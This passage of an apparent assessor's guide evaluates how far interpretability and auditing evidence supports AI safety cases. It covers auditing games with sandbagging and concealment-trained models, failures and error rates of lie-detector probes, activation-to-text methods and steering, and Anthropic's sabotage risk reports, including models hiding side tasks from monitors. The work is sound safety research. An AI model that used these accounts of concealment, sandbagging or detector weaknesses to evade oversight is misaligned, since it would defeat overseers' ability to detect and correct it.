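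4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.19.

The upper limit is the success rate at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of one or more failures, so 1 − *p*⁴ = 0.025 and *p* ≈ 0.99. If we count five exercises with one failure, the interval is still about 28% to 99%. Seven successes in ten give an interval of about 35% to 93%. The auditor caught all three saboteurs and correctly cleared two benign models, but these results are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29% and a false-alarm rate as high as 84%.

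The audits found the fault in 15 of 19 models. Counting models instead of exercises gives a narrower interval, about 54% to 94%, but it treats the three saboteurs as independent tests, even though the same researchers made them from the same base model and the same person audited them.

These intervals also assume that the planted faults are a random sample of the faults an assessor cares about and that the auditors used one fixed method. Neither is true here, so the real uncertainty is greater than these intervals imply. To show with 95% confidence that a method misses fewer than 10% of faults, researchers would need about 29 successes in a row. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, they would need about 299.

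### A game in which sound models looked guilty

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested for false alarms much more rigorously than Anthropic's exercises did. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A model sandbags when it hides what it can do, so that tests underestimate its dangerous capabilities. The red team, which plants the faults in such games, trained two of five models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the team prove that the models could do better. The red team could also give any of the five models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

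The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase and classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three sound ones. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

Behavioural evidence misled the auditors in both directions. The red team had trained sandbagging models to imitate the answers of a genuinely weaker model, so their mistakes looked real, while the oddities made the models that were not sandbagging look suspicious. Deception probes did better and correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many of the tests, but the double negatives also triggered them. The auditors struggled to calibrate the probes and explain their results, so they did not know how far to trust them. They lost even though internal access gave them a correct signal that the transcripts did not.

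In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test brought out the full ability of the sandbagging models, and the auditors now caught the one they had missed. But sound models sometimes also improved, and the final score was only two out of five.

Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (including five from a practice game) and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. After the game, sparse autoencoders and probes trained to detect sandbagging showed promise, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. These results justify another blind test, but an assessor should not yet count them as successes.

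### How much internal access adds

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on a larger set of faults. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to coding problems. Half learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from conversations that demonstrated it.

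The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. The milder method taught a model to imitate answers that gave nothing away, and the stronger method also penalised confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after the stronger method.

An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, all behavioural, raised this to 52–58%. They use a second model to write many varied prompts that take the target out of its usual role, for example by making it write the user's next message.

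Internal tools added much less, and the benefit depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

- On models that had learned from documents and received the milder concealment training, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average.
- On models that had learned from conversations and received the same concealment training, they made almost no difference.
- On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

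Since the four groups are the same size, the gains and losses nearly cancel out. Much of the loss comes from one tool, which steers the model towards honesty. The agent won only 22.3% of the time with it, partly because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. The other four tools added about three percentage points on average.

The internal tools sometimes helped more than their averages suggest. One model was biased against AI regulation, and with chat alone the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. When the agent also had a sparse autoencoder, it saw active features related to AI governance, which led it to ask about policy. It then succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts. But two of the behavioural tools did better, with 15 of 16 each. For another model, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the internal tools helped.

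Sometimes a tool found the evidence and the agent failed to use it. On the model that faked solutions to coding problems, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might do better, so AuditBench may understate how useful the internal tools are. It also allows the agent ten guesses, which a real auditor does not get, so its success rates are generous in that respect. Because every model in the set has a planted fault, the results give no false-alarm rate.

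Each tool had 896 attempts, which makes the percentages fairly precise for these models. But the attempts cover only 14 behaviours, so the percentages are much less reliable for predicting how a tool would do on other behaviours.

The internal tools probably looked better in the sandbagging game because of the kind of fault planted there. Most of AuditBench's behaviours show up in what a model writes once someone asks the right question, so a tool that generates more varied questions will often reveal them. A model that copies a weaker model's mistakes leaves far less evidence in its answers. An assessor should therefore expect internal access to add most where a fault leaves few traces in behaviour, although the evidence comes from one small game.

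### Activation-to-text methods and concealment

Some of the most encouraging results for tools that examine a model's internals come from models trained to hide a secret word. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a system that answers questions about a model's activations. The researchers used it to uncover the secret word of a model trained to give hints about the word but never say it.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks whether an activation-to-text method is merely guessing from the text the model is reading. The researchers gave the same text to three models with different secret words. The right word appeared in the method's output at 12% to 25% of the positions they read, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations. However, a single word that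 a model constantly hints at is much easier to detect than a goal it rarely acts on.

The results are worse for models trained to conceal. In AuditBench, activation oracles were one of the two best internal tools, but even in the easiest group they beat ordinary chat on only 8 of the 14 behaviours. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to AuditBench's models. In single exchanges, with one way of choosing which activations to read, the detection score was 0.40 for models with no concealment training, 0.31 after the milder training and zero after the stronger. In longer conversations, there was still a weak signal of 0.08. This was a small test, with five runs per model, and it did not let an agent use the readings to decide what to ask next.

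Still, the drop should worry anyone who hopes to use interpretability as an independent line of evidence. The concealment training penalised what the models said and did not target the internal tools. Yet those tools also became less useful, both in this test and in AuditBench. If larger studies confirm this, concealment training could weaken behavioural and internal evidence at the same time.

Training an interpretability tool for longer does not always improve its results. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested methods that turn a model's activations into text, on tasks such as revealing hidden knowledge and catching an undisclosed fabrication. Every score improved early in the tool's training, but extended training could lower some of them. An assessor therefore needs test results for the exact version of the tool that the developer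 used.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually create them with brief training on a narrow topic, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals. A fault that developed gradually throughout training might be more spread out. Treutlein and colleagues also note that their saboteurs were not trained to notice tests, whereas a real saboteur might behave well whenever it suspected an audit.

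Planted faults may also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into their models, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbagged naturally might have to work out when to underperform, and its written reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. The study's setup is closer to a case where a malicious developer tries to fool evaluators than to one where a fault arises by accident.

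The way researchers plant a fault can matter as much as the fault. AuditBench trained models to have the same 14 behaviours in different ways. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that learned the behaviours from documents and received the milder concealment training, but 22.2% for models that learned them from conversations and received the stronger concealment training. *The Model Organism Lottery*, a July 2026 assessment of how rigorous such benchmarks are, states in its subtitle that interpretability results depend strongly on training methodology.

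*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar dependence in medical models with planted gender or race bias. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often an auditor with behavioural tools found it (correlation 0.79). For internal tools, the pattern depended on the bias. One such tool revealed less about gender-biased models that kept more of their original chat quality, but more about race-biased models that were more accurate at their task. A developer could therefore unintentionally raise or lower a tool's score through the way it makes its test models.

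Some models may barely show their planted faults. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, and only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, the ordinary model used for comparison. When an auditor fails to find a fault that the model barely has, the benchmark counts a miss, though that miss might not matter to a real assessor. Sheshadri and colleagues used a less demanding test, confirming that all their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more than the original model did.

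A tool that helps auditors find planted faults may therefore not help them as much with natural ones, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) acknowledges about its own use of auditing games. Researchers can give up some realism to get a cleaner measurement. In *Pando* (2026), they train a model to make yes-or-no decisions by a known rule that an auditor cannot recover from the transcript alone. They then measure how well the auditor predicts new decisions with and without an internal tool. This comparison isolates the tool's contribution, which Anthropic's whole-audit exercises cannot do.

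The researchers argue that a method which struggles in such a simple setting is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. Even a method that does well has passed a much weaker test than a real audit, because a fixed rule for yes-or-no decisions is much simpler than a hidden goal that a model pursues only when there are no signs of monitoring.

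## Error rates and validity checks of interpretability methods

Auditing games measure how well a whole investigation works, including the people or agents who carry it out. Safety cases often cite narrower evidence, such as a probe that flagged no deception in 20,000 transcripts. To weigh that evidence, an assessor needs the probe's error rates and some reason to think they apply to the model in question.

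### What a known error rate requires

Courts have faced the same problem with forensic evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. Judges should consider the technique's known or potential error rate, whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it, and whether standards control its use. The court set no maximum error rate and made none of these factors decisive, so a judge can still admit a technique whose error rate nobody has measured.

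In a 2016 report, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advised the White House, reviewed forensic methods such as matching fingerprints, bullets and bite marks. It considered such a method valid only if studies had measured how often it gives wrong answers on samples whose true source the researchers know. The samples should resemble real casework, the examiners should not know the answers, and people with no stake in the result should run the studies. PCAST distinguished this general validity from validity in a particular case, where the laboratory must show that its examiner applied the method reliably.

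PCAST concluded that fingerprint analysis passed the general test and bite-mark analysis failed it. It also concluded that false fingerprint matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. The US Department of Justice later rejected the claim that only studies of this kind can establish an error rate.

Neither standard binds an AI regulator, but *Daubert* supplies a good question and PCAST describes what a satisfactory answer would look like. For a detector that reads a model's activations, a known error rate requires four things:

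- **Labelled cases.** Researchers must know which test transcripts contain the fault and which do not.
- **A fixed threshold.** A probe produces a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms, so researchers should fix it before they see the test results.
- **A stated population.** A 1% false-alarm rate could mean 1% of conversations or 1% of the steps in an agent's work. If it applies to steps, and the errors are independent, an honest task of 50 steps has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm.
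- **Evidence that the rate carries over.** The model in the safety case may differ from the models in the test, and people may use it differently.

### Probes

In *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a simple probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, using prompts that told the model to be honest or dishonest. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. At that threshold, they reported that it caught 96% of the deceptive responses in a role-play test.

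In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by following the released code, which differed from the original paper's description. The paper described giving each response one score, averaged over its tokens (the word fragments a model processes). The code instead set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the responses. When they set the threshold as the paper described, the probe caught only 73.2% of the deceptive responses. Its miss rate rose from 4% to about 27%, although neither the probe nor the model had changed. An assessor who saw only the published figure could not have known that it depended on how the threshold was set.

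Cooney and his co-authors, who work at AISI, also tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters. When the researchers prompted the models to lie about trivia, the detectors generally worked better on more capable models. They did much worse on 13 models that the researchers had trained to hold a secret and deny it, such as a belief that the user is a woman. The researchers scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median score fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A new probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

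The older probe still had some signal. Given one lie and one honest answer, it scored the lie higher about 75% of the time. This measure, called AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. The problem was the threshold, which had been set on ordinary chat and worked badly for these models. Researchers could correct it with labelled lies from the same model, but an assessor who is trying to find out whether a model lies does not have them.

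A probe may also learn to detect something that merely accompanies lying in its training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most of the probes did well when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, but the instructions alone were enough to tell the two apart. When both kinds of answer followed the same character instructions, the "did you lie?" probe's AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.90 to 0.33. That is worse than chance, so the probe usually rated the false answers as more honest than the true ones.

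In another test, the researchers asked the model to do a simple sum and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answer as the honest one, and the exception got a different test completely backwards. A new probe, trained to ignore these distractions, passed every test. But on a different model, Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three tests for known distractions and still failed when both answers followed the character's instructions. There are probably other distractions that nobody has identified.

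Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained larger probes, some of which combine many layers and tokens, on up to 152,980 labelled transcripts, and tested them on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something the user had not asked for. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read the agents' actions without their reasoning. The probes' advantage was clearer at a strict threshold. With false alarms at 1% of steps, the best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began than a monitor using the model Kimi K3 did.

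This is good evidence that probes can be useful monitors, but weaker evidence for the 1% false-alarm rate. The researchers chose the threshold that produced that rate on the test data, so the rate on new data could be higher. They also had to ask the agents a more specific question on the second set of tasks, because broader questions caused false alarms in long episodes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the AISI study. The probes separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC above 90% on five of the eight, a large improvement on earlier probes. But a much simpler method did about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probes. It compared how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" when asked about its honesty.

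The eighth model shows how an error rate can fail to carry over from one setting to another. The researchers trained it to secretly steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with free users. When business customers asked about the goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When free users asked, it caught 2%. One line of the model's instructions therefore raised the miss rate from 6% to 98%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may in some sense "believe" that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was right about that persona, but a safety case that used this result to claim the model had no hidden goal would still be wrong.

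Tests on smaller models can sometimes predict a probe's error rate on a large one. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 models. Results from the three smallest, with up to 3 billion parameters, predicted the probe error on a 72-billion-parameter model to within two percentage points in 73% of cases. Assuming that the error would stay the same as on the 3-billion-parameter model was that accurate in only 18%. Such predictions could help a developer plan its tests, but they were off by more than two points in about a quarter of cases. Extrapolation also cannot provide labels for a kind of deception that researchers have never observed.

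Detectors can also lose accuracy when someone trains or prompts a model against them.

### The shortage of labelled deception

All these error rates depend on researchers knowing which transcripts are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack reliable examples of strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. To label a transcript as strategic deception, researchers have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

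Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without intending to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a similarly simple response. Other examples may be fiction. In one honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and racing adrenaline, which suggests that it treated the prompt as a writing exercise. A prompt can also change what a model believes. After Smith and his co-authors told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Gemini might therefore be sincere when it says it is Qwen.

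The usual workarounds only partly solve this problem. Researchers can look for statements that the model believes are false, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, but this misses deception that uses true statements. They can label transcripts using the model's written reasoning, but this counts any deception the model does not write down as honest, and those are the cases where an assessor most needs evidence from the model's internals. They can also train a belief into a model, but they still have to check that the model holds it.

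Cooney and colleagues found that the labels can be unreliable. One published dataset pressures models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. When they had another model check the supposedly correct answers in transcripts labelled as lies, it disagreed with 34% of them. The researchers also point out that testing is circular, because it requires some way to detect a lie before anyone can prove that a test model is lying. Tests therefore leave out lies that no current method can detect, so measured miss rates are probably too low.

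This objection is weaker when the transcript itself shows that a statement is false, as when an agent reads in a file that a test failed and then tells the user that it passed. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes mainly on cases like this and estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong. An assessor can place more trust in an error rate for such statements than in one for hidden goals. Smith and his co-authors claim that nobody can yet demonstrate that detectors of strategic deception work, not that such detectors must fail.

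### What an alarm is worth when deception is rare

Even with perfect labels, a detector can be accurate and still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose that a probe catches 95% of deceptive transcripts and flags 1% of honest ones, and that 1 transcript in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million transcripts, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest transcripts. The share of alarms that are correct is

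95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

About 99 in 100 alarms are therefore false. The probe is still useful, because a reviewer who reads the flagged transcripts finds deception about 94 times as often as one who reads transcripts at random. But reviewers have to read more than 10,000 flagged transcripts to find the 95 deceptive ones, and a single alarm is not good evidence that the model was deceptive.

A second check with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the probe's. Applying it to the flagged transcripts would leave about 90 deceptive ones and 100 honest ones, so nearly half the remaining alarms would be correct. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably share many mistakes, so adding the second would help less.

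The developer could instead choose a stricter threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. If the probe still caught 95% of the deceptive transcripts, about half its alarms would be correct. But to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was that low, researchers would need to test about 30,000 honest transcripts without a single false alarm.

The miss rate matters more when the probe does not flag a transcript. With a miss rate of 5%, about 1 in 198,000 unflagged transcripts is deceptive. If the true miss rate is 50%, about 1 in 20,000 is deceptive, which is still about half the rate among all transcripts.

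### Sparse autoencoders

A feature labelled "deception" can miss deception or raise false alarms. As with a probe, researchers need labelled cases to measure how often each error occurs. They can also train an ordinary probe on the same cases and test whether the features add anything beyond the probe.

Before changing its research direction, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with an ordinary linear probe for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts (*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. No single autoencoder feature worked nearly as well. A combination of about 20 features fitted the training data but did worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts.

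The team also trained a probe on activations that the sparse autoencoder had rebuilt from its features. This probe did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder lost relevant information. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap.

The experiment covered one task, so it doesn't establish a general error rate for sparse autoencoders. But it shows why an assessor should ask how a simple baseline performed. If a simple probe catches more harmful prompts than a sparse autoencoder feature does, the fact that the feature stays inactive adds little to the safety case.

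### Activation-to-text methods

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders produce sentences, so researchers can check some of the claims in them directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim about the text against the original. They found false claims at "a substantial rate", and training the autoencoders further did not reduce that rate much.

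The method's broad claims were more reliable than its specific ones. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it correctly identified the subject but also named a source the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby positions in the text were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the rebuilt activation became. Deleting true claims made it worse by a larger amount on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify any single claim.

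*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post by a first-time contributor, goes further and says that most of the names of people, places and other things in these descriptions are false. The author reports that adding a reward for factual accuracy made the descriptions more truthful. Even if others confirm this, the reward would not directly teach the method to describe the model's motives correctly, because it checks names against the text.

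All these error rates are for claims about the text the model was reading. A safety case needs claims about what the model believed or intended, and the error rates for those could be higher or lower.

The best available check on those claims is whether the readings change when they should. In the study of evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 positions from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. They treat this 4% as an approximate false-alarm rate, but with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%.

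In a test that gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the method also reported suspicion of a test less often than Claude stated it in writing. The 50 sampled positions usually missed the short passage where Claude stated it, but descriptions taken right next to that passage did not mention a test either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the readings to compare tests. A reading of 20% does not mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

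The results also depend on which layer the method reads. On the model trained to exploit reward models' errors, the method revealed the hidden motive when it read activations from just before the model's midpoint. When it read a layer two-thirds of the way through, its output included specific biases but not the motive behind them. An assessor who saw only the output from the later layer might have concluded that the model had some odd biases but no hidden motive.

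Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, are also sensitive to wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rephrasing changed the scores by up to 10%. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a fabricated explanation about memorable brand names. Leading questions make this worse because they suggest an answer for which the oracle can produce a plausible explanation.

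Newer tools may reduce these errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens, a tool that reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers. It discards noisy data, filters out spurious words, and finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. Developers can use such comparisons to choose a tool, but an assessor also needs to know how often the best tool is wrong.

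### Steering

Steering does not give a yes-or-no answer, so its errors take a different form. It may cause bad behaviour that the model would never show in real use, or fail to bring out bad behaviour that the model has. To measure either error, researchers need a model whose real behaviour they already know.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, which are optional notes about kinds of data, to its Python code when it thought it was in a test, and to leave them out more often in real use. They also taught the model that a particular cue always meant a test. They then steered its activations away from evaluation awareness, using a direction they had extracted from the model before this training. The steered model behaved much more as it did in real use, even when the cue was present.

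This is a better test of steering than the one on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where nobody knew how the model would behave in real use. It shows that steering can reveal behaviour that a model hides from its testers. But using type hints is a harmless habit that Hua and colleagues planted themselves, so the test does not show whether steering would also reveal a goal that a model had reasons to protect.

Steering experiments also need a control, because a large enough change to a model's activations in any direction can alter its behaviour. In a small experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions said that even numbers earned a reward. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its activations and steered the model with the difference between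 the two versions. It gave odd numbers more often than under the control, which was steering in a random direction. However, the behaviour was fragile and appeared not to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

A null result from steering is hard to interpret. If a model still behaves well after being steered away from evaluation awareness, its good behavior may not depend on believing it is being tested, or the steering may not have removed that belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that steering Opus 4.6 in this way lowered the readings of evaluation awareness from their activation-to-text method. This is encouraging, but it checks one unproven method against another. In six of the nine alignment tests, the readings were close to zero before any steering, so the steering had little awareness to remove.

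### Testing methods on networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

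*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI researchers make similar mistakes. Its demonstration uses BERT, a small language model, with random weights in place of its trained ones. After the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations appeared to correlate with whether the review was positive. A probe also predicted this better than chance, although the network had learned nothing about films or language.

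The probe could do this because even a random network passes along some information about the words it receives. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The same paper cites studies in which sparse autoencoders found meaningful-looking features in random networks, and in which maps of the most important parts of an image still looked plausible after researchers randomised the weights.

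When researchers search through many features, it is especially important that they correct for the number of tests. If they examine 100,000 features and accept any whose link with deception would occur by chance at most one time in 1,000, they should expect about 100 false discoveries. A developer that reports only the most convincing feature should also say how many it searched.

Developers can test whether a result depends on what the model learned in training by running the whole method on a copy of the model with random weights. If a probe is right 85% of the time on the real model and 80% on the random copy, most of its success comes from the words in the prompt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found that such comparisons removed some false discoveries from probing and made many other effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise just one part of the network, or use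 a version from partway through training, to find where the information comes from.

The paper calls this check "a low bar". An explanation can pass it and still be wrong, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same data equally well. An assessor does, however, have good reason to disregard a finding that fails the check.

### How much remains unexplained

Researchers measure what their methods leave out in several ways. For methods that rebuild activations, the usual measure is the fraction of variance explained:

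1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders reconstruct 60% to 80% of the variation in a model's activations and miss the rest. This percentage is a poor guide to usefulness across models. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less accurately than those for two smaller models, but its descriptions did best on four of the five tests of whether they contained information the researchers expected to find.

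The overall score is also a very poor measure of how well a method detects rare events. Suppose a model represents a harmful plan on 1 token in 1,000, and the plan accounts for 5% of the variation in the activation there. A method that always missed the plan would lose only about 0.00005 from its overall score. A developer could therefore report an excellent score for a method that never detects the plan the assessor is worried about.

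A more practical measure is to put the rebuilt activations back into the model and see how much worse it predicts text. When OpenAI did this in 2024 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features, GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoder had left out information that GPT-4 uses to predict text, though nobody could say what that information was.

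*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method for tracing how a model reaches an answer gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and their prompts were much shorter than the tasks that agents now carry out.

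Anthropic's method may also leave much of a transcript unexamined. It generates about 500 tokens of description for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. In their study of evaluation awareness, 50 positions would cover 1% of a 5,000-token response, at one layer of the model.

These measures count different things, so an assessor cannot add them up to get the share of a model that researchers understand. None of them gives the probability that the unexplained part contains a dangerous goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team considers its field "weak at being complete or precise" and has chosen to work on problems that do not require high-confidence explanations, such as finding out whether a model that inserted a security flaw was scheming or confused. Investigators can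 examine that single action in detail, but a claim that the model has no harmful goal also covers everything the methods leave unexplained.

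## How developers have used interpretability in published risk reports

Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic published five reports assessing how likely its models are to commit sabotage. Here, sabotage means a model using its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by falsifying safety research results. The reports aren't full safety cases, but they argue from evidence to a risk rating, and all but the earliest draw on interpretability. An assessor can look up which claim the interpretability evidence supports, how much weight Anthropic gives it, and how much of the argument would remain without it.

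### A first report without interpretability

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 as practice for reports that the company's policy might later require. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

The argument had three main claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks even when told to, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were consistent across interactions. The evidence for the third claim came mostly from an audit that used well over a dozen behavioural tests and hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model.

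An audit that finds no dangerous goals is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them. Anthropic had fairly good evidence that Opus 4 could not hide such goals. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmful side task while appearing to work only on its main task. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing, it could not keep the side task out of its reasoning, which made it easy to catch.

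Anthropic (2025) wrote that its risk assessment of Opus 4 had not used tools based on the model's internals "in any significant way", though it expected such tools to give firmer assurance in future against models that deliberately undermine their tests. It added that if it had not already deployed models of similar design and scale, it would have worried more that Opus 4 was only pretending to be unreliable, and would have hoped to rely somewhat more on evidence from the model's internals.

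The pilot report is a useful baseline because Anthropic reached a rating of "very low" without interpretability. When a later report uses interpretability and gives a similar rating, the assessor can't assume that the rating depended on interpretability.

### "Likely, though not certain"

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* assessed Claude Opus 4.6 and again rated the risk "very low but not negligible". It made four claims:

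- Models trained under Anthropic's current practices are unlikely to have dangerous coherent goals, meaning goals that a model pursues consistently across many situations.
- The company's assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from that assessment.
- Opus 4.6 was too limited in its hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm under the existing safeguards.

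Interpretability supports the second and third of these. Researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of the model's internals, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated agents. Anthropic thought it "likely, though not certain" that this would have caught coherent misaligned goals that were active in a wide range of contexts. It did not think the investigation was likely to catch a goal that was inactive in the contexts studied.

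This is an unusually clear statement of what a null result covers, but it leaves out how often the investigation would miss the kind of goal it was meant to catch. "Likely" could mean 60% or 95%. Suppose an assessor starts with a 2% chance that the model has a coherent harmful goal. A null result lowers this to about 0.8% if the investigation catches 60% of such goals, and to about 0.1% if it catches 95%.

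Anthropic supported its judgement by noting that interpretability had explained a wide range of phenomena in models and had been useful in practical assessments and in exercises with model organisms. But those exercises measured the performance of whole audits, so they do not show how often the interpretability work detected problems.

Anthropic looked for agreement between several kinds of evidence, including the model's training, its measured abilities and its similarity to earlier models, rather than asking readers to depend on interpretability evidence. It said it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive conclusion by studying the model alone, and compared this to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in people.

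Without the interpretability work, most of the case would remain, but the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide its goals would look rather weak. Opus 4.6 succeeded at SHADE-Arena's side tasks 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic inferred that a model with a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught, but acknowledged that the test was not strong evidence. Another test measured whether the model could misbehave rarely enough to escape notice. Anthropic had no confidence in the results because it had so little success getting Opus 4.6 to try properly.

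The case also relied on the model's written reasoning, and some of what Anthropic said about that reasoning turned out to be wrong. In February it said it did not train its models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look a particular way. In April it disclosed that a technical error gave the code that scores training tasks access to the reasoning on some tasks, and that the error had affected Opus 4.6. A model trained this way may learn to leave out of its reasoning whatever lowers its score.

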